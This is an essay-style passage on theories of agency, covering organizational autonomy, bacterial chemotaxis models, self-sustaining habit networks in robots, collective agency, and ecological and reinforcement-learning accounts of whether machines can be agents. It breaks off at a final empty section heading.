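In *Biological Autonomy*, Moreno and Mossio distinguish two sides of organizational autonomy. In constitutive autonomy, a system produces and maintains itself, which they explain as closure of constraints. In interactive autonomy, a system regulates its exchanges with its surroundings to keep itself going. They reserve "agency" for the interactive side.

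A simple protocell, a hypothetical precursor of living cells, makes the difference easier to see. Barandiaran describes one with three reactions:

A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

F is food, W is waste, and the M molecules assemble into a membrane. Each A that enters the loop yields two, so the loop can replace what decays. It also produces the membrane that holds A, B and C together. All of this is constitutive. If the membrane let food in at a fixed rate, the protocell would last only as long as that rate suited it. With too little food the reactions would gradually stop, and with too much the protocell would burst. Interactive autonomy begins when the membrane lets in more or less food depending on the chemistry inside. Barandiaran counts this as a minimal candidate for action, although people recognize agency more easily in things that move.

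Agency begins only when a system regulates its exchanges with its environment. Closure alone consists of production and repair, and few people would call making an enzyme an action. A closed set of constraints needs energy and matter from outside, so some of its constraints, such as ion pumps, flagella and legs, act on that exchange. An ecosystem might have closure without being an agent, if nothing in it regulates the exchanges between the whole ecosystem and its surroundings.

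Moreno and Etxeberria (2005) argue that self-maintenance and action are only conceptually distinct in the simplest living systems, since a bacterium's sensing and swimming are metabolic processes like any others. The distinction therefore does not imply that organisms first maintained themselves and later learned to act. The two begin to separate in practice only with the evolution of larger organisms. Moreno's *On Minimal Autonomous Agency* also distinguishes the simplest known agent, perhaps a bacterium, from the simplest possible agent, perhaps a protocell.

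### Three conditions

Barandiaran and colleagues wanted a definition of agency that did not already assume it. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's definition does, because their artificial intelligence textbook defines an agent as anything we can view as perceiving through sensors and acting through effectors, which leaves open what makes a movement an act. Barandiaran and colleagues begin with a description they expect few people to dispute: an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in an environment. They draw three conditions from it, which they call individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

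Individuality means that the system itself, rather than an observer, draws the boundary between it and its surroundings. A table, a pen and a lamp form a "workplace" only because we have an interest in grouping them. A clock's parts are mechanically linked, but someone still has to decide what belongs to it as a clock, based on its function of telling the time. Barandiaran and colleagues think that people usually call robots agents for similar reasons, because a robot's frame moves as one piece and its behaviour looks useful or coherent to an observer.

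The argument that every agent must define its own boundary comes from Jonas. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. Some agents must therefore define themselves, as a cell does by producing itself. But this doesn't show that all agents must, because a single self-defining observer would stop the regress and could then draw boundaries around any number of robots. A better reason for the condition is its connection with norms. Success and failure have to make a difference to something, and something that counts as a single thing only because we describe it that way is a poor candidate.

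### The gliding bird and the diver

Interactional asymmetry means that the agent is the source of the interaction. A cell and the pond it lives in constantly affect each other, and there is no physical reason to treat either as the source. To call part of this exchange an action, we need some sense in which it comes from the cell.

One proposal, which Barandiaran and colleagues find in Kauffman and in Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno, is that an agent supplies and channels the energy for its actions. This works well for distinguishing a cell that pumps ions out through its membrane from one that bursts when water floods in. It works badly for a gliding bird, which is flying somewhere even though the wind supplies most of the energy and the bird moves its wings only slightly. We could say that these slight movements cause the flight, but then "cause" no longer means "supply the energy".

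Another proposal is to record both sides of the interaction and test statistically whether changes in the system's internal mechanisms reliably come before changes in its surroundings. The usual measures assume that the statistical properties of the data stay constant and that the interactions are only weakly non-linear, which is often untrue. They also have trouble distinguishing a man who dives off a cliff into the sea from one who falls off it. Gravity and air resistance dominate both descents, and the physical difference is confined to a split second at the edge. A large sample of nearly identical dives and falls might reveal that difference, but a dive is an action even if it happens only once.

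Barandiaran and colleagues therefore settle for something weaker than causation, which they call modulation. An agent alters the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other:

(1) dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

(2) dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

(3) Δp = H_T(S), where p ∈ Q

S is the state of the agent and E is the state of its environment. The left-hand sides of equations 1 and 2 are the rates at which these states change, and F and G are the rules by which they change. Both rules take both states as input, so these equations treat the agent and the environment alike. Q is the set of conditions and constraints under which the rules hold, including some inside the agent. The parameter p represents the conditions in Q that the agent can alter, Δp is the alteration, and H is the rule by which the agent's own state produces Δp. T is the limited period for which equation 3 applies.

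While the diver stands on the cliff, he and his surroundings interact through solid ground. The muscle movements of his jump are changes in S. They remove the ground's support, which is the change in p, and equations 1 and 2 then describe a body in free fall. The same movements in the middle of a field would produce a hop, so what he does also depends on the rest of Q. The bird fits the equations too, because it moves its wings slightly to change how the wind acts on it, while the wind continues to power its flight.

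The equations exclude a man blown off the cliff by a gust of wind, because he did not cause the change in p, but they do not clearly exclude one who trips over his own feet, since his muscle movements altered p much as the diver's did. Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge that asymmetry does not cover whether a modulation is aimed at a particular outcome.

Barandiaran and colleagues use normativity to distinguish the diver from the man who tripped. Under this condition, an agent modulates its interaction with the environment to satisfy a norm of its own, which they call regulation. The diver can enter the water badly, whereas the man who tripped was not attempting anything he could do well or badly. A norm may originate outside the individual, as social norms do, provided that the individual adopts it and is affected by success or failure in meeting it. They advise researchers not to treat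 a system as a model of agency if it only optimizes a function fixed by someone else.

### Tremors, osmosis and a warm kitten

According to Barandiaran and colleagues, each condition is necessary for agency and the three together are sufficient. They apply them to five cases:

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does the interaction follow its own norm? | Is it an agent? |
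|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the result benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The gas fails at the first step because only the container gives it a limit. In passive osmosis, a difference in concentration drives water across the cell's membrane. The result may be just what the cell needs, but the cell's organization does nothing to bring it about. The kitten and a patient during surgery are in the same position, because each has a norm that somebody else's activity satisfies. The tremor, by contrast, comes from the person but serves no norm of hers.

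These verdicts apply to particular interactions. The same kitten may well be an agent when it crawls towards its mother to suckle, and the person with Parkinson's disease is an agent when she picks up a cup.

### The definition, clause by clause

The three conditions are a test for agents, but they do not specify what kind of system could pass it. For that purpose Barandiaran and colleagues offer what they call a generative definition, which describes an organization that would produce all three properties. A system S is an agent for a particular coupling C with an environment E if and only if it meets these clauses:

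- **1.** S is an open autonomous system in E, meaning that:
  - **1.1.** S is a network of processes in which every process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and any of them would tend to run down if isolated from the network.
  - **1.2.** E consists of the processes outside S that can affect S and that S affects.
  - **1.3.** S depends on certain conditions, which S itself specifies and which in turn depend on E.
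- **2.** S modulates the coupling C adaptively, where:
  - **2.1.** Modulation is a change, dependent on S, in the constraints that determine the coupling between S and E.
  - **2.2.** Adaptive means that this change helps to maintain some of the processes that make up S.

Clause 1.1 defines the agent's individuality by combining operational closure with precariousness. Sunlight sustains a photosynthetic bacterium but does not depend on it, so sunlight is not part of the bacterium. Nave's objection to circles of processes applies here, because her swingball robot and its ball also form a precarious, operationally closed network.

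Clause 1.2 defines the environment relative to the system, so anything that passes through a bacterium without affecting it is not part of its environment. Under clause 1.3, the bacterium's chemistry determines what it needs, but whether it gets it depends on its surroundings. Together with clause 1.1, this is meant to yield norms, since some changes would break up the network and others would not.

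Clause 2.1 restates equation 3 in words. Clause 2.2 is weaker than Di Paolo's adaptivity, which requires a system to detect that it is in danger. The clause requires only that the change help, so a tremor that happened to warm a freezing patient would seem to meet it. Barandiaran and colleagues also give a one-sentence version, in which an agent regulates its coupling "according to the norms established by its own viability conditions". This version rules out the tremor, but the detailed clauses do not explain what it means to act "according to" a norm.

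Clause 1.1 does not require the processes to be chemical, whereas Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno tie autonomy to metabolism. Both views are what Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, calls constitutive accounts, as opposed to dynamical or ecological accounts that start from how a system behaves.

### How *E. coli* finds food

Chemotaxis is movement towards or away from a chemical. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* does it by alternating between straight runs and random tumbles. Its flagella, rotating filaments that work like propellers, produce runs by turning anticlockwise and tumbles by briefly turning clockwise. A chain of signalling proteins connects receptors in the membrane to the flagella. It controls when the bacterium tumbles by comparing the present concentration of an attractant with its recent concentration.

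The path of a single bacterium hardly looks directed, and the drift towards food is clear only in a population. The bacterium has no access to its position or to the gradient in space, which is apparent only to an observer. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that it can rely only on a single quantity, which rises and falls as the flagella turn.

*E. coli* is the standard example of an agent, but its chemotaxis may not depend on its metabolism. In 1969 Julius Adler reported that the bacterium swims towards some chemicals that it cannot metabolize and ignores others that it metabolizes extensively. Certain mutants could still metabolize an attractant but no longer swam towards it. Adler concluded that metabolizing a chemical is neither necessary nor sufficient for being attracted to it. If so, metabolism builds the receptors and motors but has no influence on what they do from moment to moment.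 The bacterium's norms would come from its metabolism and its behaviour from its receptors, and only natural selection would make the behaviour fit the norms. The table describes a bacterium whose chemotaxis does depend on its metabolism, so Adler's *E. coli* would not fit it.

*A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) reviews several later experiments that complicate Adler's picture. In another bacterium, *Azospirillum brasilense*, blocking the metabolism of an attractant eliminates attraction to that chemical but not to others. Adler had found that glycerol does not attract *E. coli*, but Igor Zhulin and collaborators later observed attraction at similar concentrations. *E. coli* can also perform limited chemotaxis after losing most of its usual signalling pathway. One possible explanation is fumarate, a product of ordinary metabolism that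 acts directly on the flagellar motor and makes tumbling more likely.

### Steering by metabolism

Egbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of chemotaxis. In metabolism-independent chemotaxis, receptors alone control the flagella. In metabolism-dependent chemotaxis, metabolism influences the pathway between receptors and flagella. In metabolism-based chemotaxis, metabolism controls the flagella directly, without any receptors. Existing simulations all assumed the first kind, so Egbert and colleagues simulated the third.

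Each simulated bacterium contains a catalyst that uses a material resource and an energy resource to make more of itself, and that also decays. The more catalyst there is, the more likely the bacterium is to tumble. A well-fed bacterium therefore tumbles on the spot, while a hungry one wanders at random until it finds food. Egbert and colleagues call this strategy selective stopping. It is cruder than comparing past and present concentrations, but it needs no sensors.

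They spread 100 of these bacteria evenly over a square and ran six experiments:

1. With one source of food, the bacteria gathered around it.
2. When a second kind of food was available everywhere, they mostly stayed where they were.
3. With different foods in two corners, they gathered in both. Halfway through, the experimenters added a chemical that made one food impossible to metabolize, and the bacteria stopped gathering there but continued to gather at the other.
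4. With food everywhere and a metabolic poison in one region, they moved away from the poison.
5. One food was useless to a bacterium until it had picked up another chemical on the far side of the square. Only bacteria that had done so were attracted to the food.
6. With two resources increasing in different directions and a poison in between, they gathered where the combination let their metabolism run well enough.

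The fourth result is the most striking, because nothing in the bacteria detects the poison. The poison slows their metabolism, so they tumble less and wander off. A bacterium with fixed responses to particular chemicals would need a receptor that binds the poison, which could have evolved only if its ancestors had encountered something similar. Egbert and colleagues also imagine two chemicals that are poisonous separately but nourishing together. Bacteria guided by their metabolism would avoid each one alone and approach the mixture. Bacteria with fixed responses could do the same, but only with extra machinery for that particular case.

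In a follow-up, *Behavioral metabolution*, Egbert and colleagues describe this as evaluating a new situation on the spot. When a bacterium meets a compound that activates a new metabolic pathway, the effect on its metabolism immediately changes its behaviour.

The simulation is a proof of concept. The bacteria use no energy to move and never use up the food around them. Egbert and colleagues also report that chemotaxis does not strictly require the catalyst to make more of itself, and that a simpler reaction would have captured much of the behaviour. So the experiments show the advantage of letting behaviour depend on an internal state that everything in the surroundings can affect, but they do not show that this state has to belong to a system that produces itself.

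Steering by metabolism alone is not always best, either. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, simulated a bacterium that dies if its metabolism runs down and bursts if it grows too much. Egbert added the bursting limit by hand, since otherwise the best policy would have been to eat as fast as possible. He compared four rules for adjusting the food supply:

- Keeping food at a fixed level fails when the metabolism is so weak that it needs extra food to recover.
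- Responding to the level of metabolic products sometimes increases the food for too long, so that the bacterium bursts before it can reduce the supply. This rule survived fewer starting conditions than keeping food at a fixed level.
- Responding to how fast the level of products is changing survived more starting conditions than either, although it sometimes left the bacterium close to death.
- A switch did best. It used the rate of change when metabolic products were scarce and a target level of food when they were plentiful.

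The right response depends on both the surroundings and the state of the metabolism, so a rule based on only one will sometimes be wrong. Receptors can also respond to traces of a chemical that are too faint to affect metabolism but indicate that there is more nearby. An organism with some fixed wiring may therefore look after itself better than one with none.

### Parameters, spider's webs and central controllers

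Barandiaran and colleagues admit that their account of asymmetry is incomplete, because whether something counts as a parameter or a variable is often the modeller's choice. A modeller could treat the diver's contact with the ground as one more variable in equations 1 and 2. Equation 3 would then be redundant, and the asymmetry would vanish without any change in the diver. Barandiaran and colleagues reply that some constraints, such as the cliff edge, can't easily be treated this way, but they say a principled criterion would still be highly desirable. Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia, in *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*, looked for one in integrated information theory, which measures how far a system works as a whole rather than as separate parts. They describe the mathematical measurement of agency as still at an early stage.

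The agent's boundary is also uncertain. Barandiaran and colleagues ask whether features of the environment that continually depend on an agent should count as part of that agent. For example, a spider survives on the food its web catches, and it continually repairs the web. Under a literal reading of clause 1.1, the web might be part of the spider.

The hardest puzzle is what does the regulating. A system's norms come from how all its processes depend on one another, and Barandiaran and colleagues ask how the system can be sensitive to something so spread out. They hold that the system as a whole must do the modulating, not a subsystem acting as a central controller. A subsystem that followed a fixed norm regardless of the state of the rest of the agent would act on the agent like an outside constraint. Yet regulation seems to need specialized parts. The organizational approach explains regulation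 by mechanisms separate from basic metabolism, and the signalling proteins of *E. coli* are a clear case of a subsystem that steers the bacterium.

The argument against a central controller excludes only a subsystem that works independently of the rest, so it does not fully support its conclusion. A signalling pathway could do all the steering and still not be independent, because metabolism constantly influences it. On this reading, metabolism-dependent chemotaxis counts as action, but Adler's version does not.

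Reflexes are a difficult case, and Barandiaran and colleagues leave open whether they count as actions. A reflex can help an organism survive even though its mechanism operates separately from the rest of the body. If reflexes are not actions, some of the simplest behaviour in nature falls outside agency. If they are, fixed wiring is enough for the interactive side of autonomy, and the argument that a robot with fixed wiring is not an agent must depend on the fact that it does not produce itself.

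## Habits as a second basis for autonomy

A smoker who leaves a warm restaurant to light a cigarette in the rain is acting on purpose, and if her lighter doesn't work, she has failed at something. If all her norms came from her metabolism, going out to smoke would itself be an error, like a bacterium swimming towards poison. People also write books and vote, which does little to keep them alive.

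In the chapter *Sensorimotor agency* of their book *Sensorimotor Life*, Di Paolo, Buhrmann and Barandiaran (2017) argue that biological well-being cannot be the only basis of agency, because many animals have interests beyond survival. They therefore look for self-maintenance in behaviour itself, and propose that an agent can also consist of a network of habits that keep one another going.

### How a habit keeps itself going

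A habit depends on connections in the brain, on the body and on reliable features of the surroundings. Someone who cycles to work every day strengthens the connections that make cycling easy, which makes her more likely to cycle the next day. Exercising the habit maintains it, but the habit is precarious because it fades if she stops cycling for long enough.

Habits can also support each other. For example, running every morning might make a woman tired enough to go to bed early, and going to bed early gets her up in time to run. Sensorimotor autonomy is the self-maintenance of a network of such habits that covers much of what an animal does.

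The network's norms are the conditions under which it persists. A run of late parties would be bad for the woman's routine even if it did her body no harm, and her routine might survive an injury she ought to rest. *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* (2022) also compares the network with a cell, because each has to avoid falling apart and so has a problem of its own.

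Neuroscientists often contrast habits with goal-directed action, so habits may seem an odd basis for agency. In a classic kind of experiment, a rat that lacks salt takes the familiar route to water instead of the route to the saltiest water. In *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, Egbert and Barandiaran (2014) reply that psychology once had a richer idea of habit. William James called animals "bundles of habit", and behaviourists later reduced a habit to the probability that a stimulus triggers a response. Egbert and Barandiaran add that recent experiments suggest the brain's habitual and goal-directed systems are more integrated than researchers had thought.

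That makes it plausible that habits contribute to purposeful action. The rat is still a difficulty, because its habit persists even though it harms the rat. If persistence is the standard, the habit counts as a success even though the rat may not be succeeding. Egbert and Barandiaran leave open whether a single habit could be an agent or whether agency requires a whole network that regulates itself.

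### A robot that forms habits

Egbert and Barandiaran built a computer model to show how a pattern of behaviour could maintain itself. They compare such a pattern to a path across a field. Walkers wear down the grass, the bare ground attracts more walkers, and the grass grows back wherever people stop walking.

In the model, the "field" is the set of all possible combinations of sensor and motor readings. A robot with one light sensor and one motor has a two-dimensional field, and its current readings are a point x in it. The controller works as follows:

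1. **Storing.** As the robot moves, the controller creates records called nodes. Each node contains a position p (the readings at that moment), a velocity v (how the readings were changing) and a weight w, which starts at 0. The controller adds a node only where there are few already.
2. **Weighting and decay.** Every node steadily loses weight, but gains weight whenever the robot's readings come close to p.
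3. **Steering.** Ten time units after its creation, a node begins to influence the motors. It makes them change as they were changing when the controller stored it, and it also pulls them towards the stored readings. The controller averages the influence of all the nodes, giving more say to those that are nearby or heavy.

The weight changes at this rate:

dw/dt = −1 + 10d

d = 2 / (1 + exp(1000‖p − x‖²))

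Here ‖p − x‖ is the distance between the stored and current readings, with every sensor and motor scaled to run from 0 to 1. A node gains 9 units of weight per unit of time when the robot is exactly at p, where d is 1, and loses 1 when the robot is far away and d is almost 0. Its weight therefore stays steady if the robot spends about a tenth of its time at p. A node that the robot never revisits loses half its influence in about 440 time units.

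The controller sets only the motors. The next sensor readings depend on the robot's body and location, so a habit can form only if the body and surroundings allow the same pattern of sensing and movement to recur.

Egbert and Barandiaran first tested a robot that could move along a line containing a light. For 20 time units, a training program moved the robot back and forth on one side of the light. When the habit controller took over, the robot kept moving in much the same way. At time 35 they put it back at its starting point, and it soon returned to the trained movement. It could not learn some patterns, such as swinging widely for ten seconds and then narrowly for ten, because nothing in its readings indicates when to switch.

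They then gave a robot two wheels and two light sensors and trained it for 100 time units to approach or avoid a light. Every 50 time units they moved the robot to a random place. It kept approaching or avoiding the light long after the training, and a robot trained to wiggle on its way to the light still wiggled. By then the original nodes would have lost most of their influence if the behaviour had not kept renewing them.

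The last experiment involved no training. The controller started with 5,000 nodes from random walks through the space of readings, and the robot still settled into repeated patterns, such as circling the light in a square with rounded corners. Some patterns were temporary. One robot turned in tight loops that brought it a little closer to the light each time, until it reached readings where other nodes took over.

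The 2022 study used a later version in which a node loses all influence once its weight runs out, and the robot moves at random in unfamiliar situations. In one run, a robot with light sensors developed several habits, following a moving light in some and avoiding it in others. It dropped one habit after about time 1,200 and briefly returned to it three times near the end of the run. The researchers chose this run from ten for its variety, and some of the others quickly settled into a single pattern.

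### Is the habit an agent?

In *Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual*, Egbert (2018) applied the three conditions of agency to this kind of model and found them largely met. Egbert argued that certain structures in the simulation are autonomous individuals that can adapt to changes in their surroundings in ways that help them persist.

These individuals are patterns of activity, and the robot is only where they occur. A habit includes both the nodes and the repeated movement that renews them, so it extends into the robot's body and surroundings. If someone locked the robot's wheels, its habits would disappear but the robot would remain.

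Egbert also compared the habits' adaptation with two kinds of bacterial chemotaxis, one independent of metabolism and one controlled by it. The comparison bears on whether a habit regulates itself. A change in behaviour can happen to help a habit persist, as fixed receptors can happen to lead a bacterium to food. The change is stronger evidence of agency if it occurs because the habit is at risk of disappearing.

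### Agents that are not alive

If a network of habits is enough for agency, an agent does not have to be alive. An engineer could try to give a robot what Di Paolo called "a way of life" without giving it a metabolism.

Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering systems that include people. Being alive is not one of the three conditions, so Tomczyk asks whether a person and a device could meet them together. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that someone who constantly exchanges information with a device can form a single cognitive system with it. One example might be a blind person using a device that turns images into touch. Tomczyk holds that such a system sets its own boundary, originates its own activity and pursues something of value to it.

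Tomczyk grants that the human part does all of this, which makes it hard to see why the agent is the whole system and not a person with a useful tool. Part of Tomczyk's answer is that an observer may choose which system to examine. Fred Cummins made this point about the kitten whose mother warms it. If we treat the cat family as one system, the source of the movement is inside it. But the condition of individuality was supposed to take that choice away from observers, and it excludes very little if anyone can satisfy it by choosing a larger system.

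Groups are a better case because they have rules and patterns of interaction that no single member has. John Mingers objects that a group does not produce its members, who can leave or belong to several groups at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoided this problem by treating acts of communication as the group's components. One communication leads to another, so the network of communications produces its own parts. Mingers replies that Luhmann never properly explains how communications arise from the people who make them.

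Tomczyk also uses Dave Elder-Vass's example of a queue, which makes people wait their turn even though no individual in it can make them. Tomczyk says the queue itself produces this norm. That is doubtful, since people knew how to queue before they joined this one. A club that writes and enforces its own rules would be a more convincing example.

Tomczyk concludes that agency does not require biological life, leaving open the possibility of an artificial agent. The examples support a weaker claim, that an agent need not be a living thing as a whole. In every example, living parts supply the goals and the activity.

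### Swarms, colonies and countries

In *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, Stapleton and Froese (2015) apply the conditions more strictly. They look for a group that is an agent and whose members are also agents.

A flock of birds does not meet the conditions for genuine agency. In a well-known simulation, realistic flocking emerges when each bird avoids collisions, matches its neighbours' speed and direction, and stays near the others. The flock may count as an individual, and it moves itself around. But if the birds don't follow these rules, there is no flock, so the flock can never be doing badly and act to recover. Stapleton and Froese therefore conclude that it has no norms of its own.

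An ant colony does have such conditions. When its food stores run low or its nest gets too hot, the ants respond in ways that bring the colony back within its limits. Guards keep out ants from other colonies, and workers die defending the nest. The colony also produces new ants, which answers the objection Mingers raised about human groups. Stapleton and Froese regard social insects as perhaps the clearest case of collective agency, although a colony moves to a new nest only by each ant walking there. In *How an Agential Account of Biological Individuality Can Come Apart*, Mann similarly uses honey bees to argue that a biological agent and an organism are not always the same thing.

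The cells of the human body produce themselves much as bacteria do, but the body controls them so tightly that it can make some of them kill themselves. Stapleton and Froese suggest that a cell may still be an agent within its own small surroundings. They also think countries and other institutions might be agents, since these outlast their members and have norms of their own. They add that we should not want a society to become too much like an organism, because its members would lose their freedom.

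Stapleton and Froese see nothing in the definition that rules out artificial systems. The practical problem is that the software "agents" in a group are not agents in this sense, and their interactions would somehow have to give rise to a new individual with needs. Stapleton and Froese knew of no system that had achieved this.

### Does a habit need a living body?

Many enactivists hold that only a living, mortal body can give an agent something to lose. In an animal, cells build and repair the connections that store a habit, so the habit seems to depend on metabolism. Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (not) to model autonomous behaviour*, describe autonomous systems as the result of processes that sustain an identity under precarious circumstances. In the simulation, the circumstances are precarious only because Egbert and Barandiaran put −1 in an equation, which makes nodes fade. They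 could delete it and no node would ever lose weight, whereas nobody can remove decay from a bacterium.

Defenders can reply that a habit may depend on a body and still have its own conditions for survival. A healthy pianist will forget a sonata she never plays, while a smoker's habit may grow stronger as her lungs fail. Metabolism makes both habits possible, but it does not determine which lasts. *Interaction Dynamics and Autonomy in Cognitive Systems* (Aguilera, 2016) treats autonomy as a form of organization that can extend to behaviour without material self-production. *Different Forms of Random Motor Activity Scaffold the Formation of Different Habits* (Zarco and Egbert, 2019) suggests that evolution can adjust how habits form so that useful ones are more likely, which would explain why habits usually suit the body.

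In the model, the nodes that steer the habit-forming robot fade when the habit stops, whereas the arm of Nave's swingball robot stays as it was when the swingball stops. Each node also helps to maintain others by steering the robot towards the readings that renew them, so a ring of nodes looks rather like a closed set of constraints. But the controller's fixed rule renews the nodes, and no habit maintains that rule or the robot's wheels. In this respect the model is closer to Nave's digger, which uses durable parts to keep rebuilding a fragile channel.

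The reply shows that habits have norms that metabolism does not dictate, which is enough to explain the smoker. It is less successful for a machine with no metabolism. A pianist who forgets how to play a sonata is already somebody for whom that is a loss, whereas the simulated robot simply replaces a lost habit with another. A network would make a stronger case than a single habit if its habits depended on one another so closely that losing a few would destroy the rest. Experimenters could test for this by deleting the nodes of one habit and seeing whether the others fade.

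## Whether an agent has to maintain itself

The enactive account of habits ties agency less closely to metabolism, but it still requires an agent to sustain itself in some way. Other philosophers drop that requirement. They agree that an agent has goals and can fail to reach them, but they trace those goals to flexible behaviour, internal organization or learning.

### Cheetahs, amoebas and missiles

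A cheetah chasing a gazelle turns left if the gazelle jumps left, and would have turned right if the gazelle had jumped right. An amoeba hunts smaller organisms in much the same way, with an entirely different body. Fulda argues that the two chases have the same explanation. Each hunter does what catching its prey requires, and would have done something else if the catch had required it. Fulda defends the ecological account of agency, which the philosopher Denis Walsh set out in a 2015 book.

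The account defines goals, repertoires and affordances partly in terms of one another. A goal is a state that a system tends to reach and keep across a range of conditions. It does so by drawing on its repertoire, the set of responses available to it. Which response it produces depends on affordances, which are joint features of the system and its surroundings that help or hinder it. For example, glucose is an affordance for a bacterium that can metabolize it for nourishment. The single-celled *Stentor roeseli* shows such a repertoire when something irritates it, switching between several avoidance behaviours in a non-random order. *Natural Agency* (Fulda 2017) places such organisms between machines and thinkers, as agents that adapt but do not respond to reasons.

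None of these definitions mentions self-maintenance. Fulda compares them with the organizational account on two requirements. An account of agency should locate it among physical causes without presupposing it, and should show that goals explain something that causes alone do not.

The organizational account meets the first demand, since closure of constraints is a physical arrangement, but Fulda thinks it fails the second. The claim that swimming helps keep a bacterium alive describes only what causes what, whereas an explanation by goals also covers what the bacterium would have done if that route to food had failed. The account also ties goals too closely to survival, since an animal that fails to catch an insect has failed at something but doesn't usually die.

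The ecological account has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It easily covers the case of the missed insect, but it treats the body as a black box, defines its terms circularly, and doesn't sharply distinguish agents from other things.

Fulda's complaint about missing alternatives is a less serious problem than the missed insect. The complaint is fair against closure alone, but less fair once adaptivity is included, because an organism that can switch between ways of living has alternatives.

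Fulda's solution is to combine the accounts. Something is gold if it has the right atomic number, however it behaves, whereas viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flowing, is a matter of behaviour. Honey and water have different molecules, but physicists can model how both flow without mentioning molecules. Fulda thinks agency resembles viscosity, so behaviour identifies the agents and closure explains how living agents can behave that way. On this view, closure is one way of being an agent, and there may be others.

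The ecological account therefore has trouble excluding machines. Fulda says that the goals of guided missiles and thermostats are derivative because designers set them. But a missile following an aircraft through its turns behaves much like the cheetah, and if behaviour defines agency, the origin of the goal should not matter. To exclude the missile, Fulda needs a further fact about where the goal came from or what depends on it, and the organizational account supplies that kind of fact.

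### Goals as patterns that help with prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett would count the missile as an agent. Dung explains in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2025) that, for Dennett, a system has a goal if attributing the goal helps us to predict, understand or control what the system does. Someone playing against a chess program can predict its moves better by assuming that it is trying to capture her queen. Assuming that a pocket calculator wants the right answer doesn't improve anyone's predictions, because there is no state it keeps seeking out. The patterns of behaviour that make such assumptions useful exist whether or not anyone notices them.

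Dung treats this as only the lowest grade of agency and measures the rest along five dimensions:

- goal-directedness, which at higher levels involves working out the value of possible outcomes
- autonomy, meaning that the system starts its own activity and relies on what it has learned
- efficacy, or affecting the world without somebody else's help
- planning, which requires learning that one step makes another possible
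- intentionality, or acting for reasons, which may require the ability to reflect on them

Other functional accounts require a particular kind of internal process. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) identifies the essential property as the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently. This criterion would exclude missiles that only correct their course, but it would not rule out all machines.

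Dung argues that agency must be possible, at least in principle, in different materials. Otherwise a machine that matched a human in behaviour and functional organization would not be an agent, which Dung finds implausible. Defenders of self-maintenance can answer that a machine that did not rebuild itself would not match a human in functional organization, since human bodies rebuild themselves. Dung also assumes from the start that artificial agents are conceivable, because a concept that excluded them could not describe how machines differ from one another. That is a good reason to want a broad concept, but it isn't evidence that a narrower one is mistaken.

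### Learning from what follows

A bird that pecks at various things finds that red pellets taste good and starts picking them out. The philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of action on cases like this, in which an internal state tracks some feature of the surroundings, and the system learns to respond to that state in a certain way because the state tracks that feature.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, objects that this theory implies that image classifiers are agents. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories by comparing its answers with the correct labels. It has internal patterns that track pandas, and it learned to answer "panda" because those patterns track pandas. Yet it pursues nothing, and its answer has no effect on which picture it gets next.

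Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, which means that the system comes to produce an output because of what the output makes possible later. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, works this way. One common method keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each action it corrects the estimate in the direction of this error:

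error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the best action in that state, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose a simple game has one move that gives 1 point and ends the round, and another that gives nothing but leads to a position where a further move gives 10 points and ends the round. Suppose also that γ is 0.9, every estimate starts at 0, and the program corrects each estimate by half its error. The first time the program makes the 10-point move, the error is 10 and the estimate for that move rises to 5. The next time it makes the move that leads to that position, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for that move rises to 2.25. This is more than the 1 point it could get immediately, so the program will now tend to give up an immediate reward for a later one.

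A program that learned to play Atari video games by this method, using only the screen and the score, is an agent on Butlin's account. Engineers could train a second program to copy its every move from examples, but Butlin denies that the copy would be an agent, because consequences played no part in its learning. Butlin and the organizational tradition therefore agree that behaviour alone does not determine whether something is an agent, but they disagree about whether the further requirement is learning from consequences or self-maintenance.

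Butlin derives norms from the same history. Like natural selection, learning preserves features because of their effects, so it too can give parts their functions. When learning also tracks how outputs lead to later rewards, the whole system acquires a goal. One drawback, which Butlin accepts, is that an exact replica of an adult human formed by chance would not at first be an agent. The organizational account handles this case better, since the replica would be maintaining itself from the start.

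In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin goes further and suggests that programs which search ahead using a model of their environment may act for reasons. Dung thinks searching ahead shows only that they calculate the value of outcomes. Dung generally gives learning a smaller role than Butlin does, holding that it raises a system's score for planning and autonomy but that a system can have minimal goals without it.

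Defenders of the organizational view can reply that engineers chose the program's reward. Barandiaran and colleagues reject such systems as models of agency, yet they accept social norms if the individual adopts them and is affected by success or failure. Failure does affect the Atari program in one sense, because it changes how the program plays. If "affected" must mean that failure threatens the program's existence, the condition assumes what Butlin denies. The program did not choose its reward, but a rat did not choose to find sugar rewarding either. The rat's body depends on sugar while the program does not depend on its score, but defenders of the organizational view need an argument to show that this difference determines which of them has goals.

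### An indestructible astronomer

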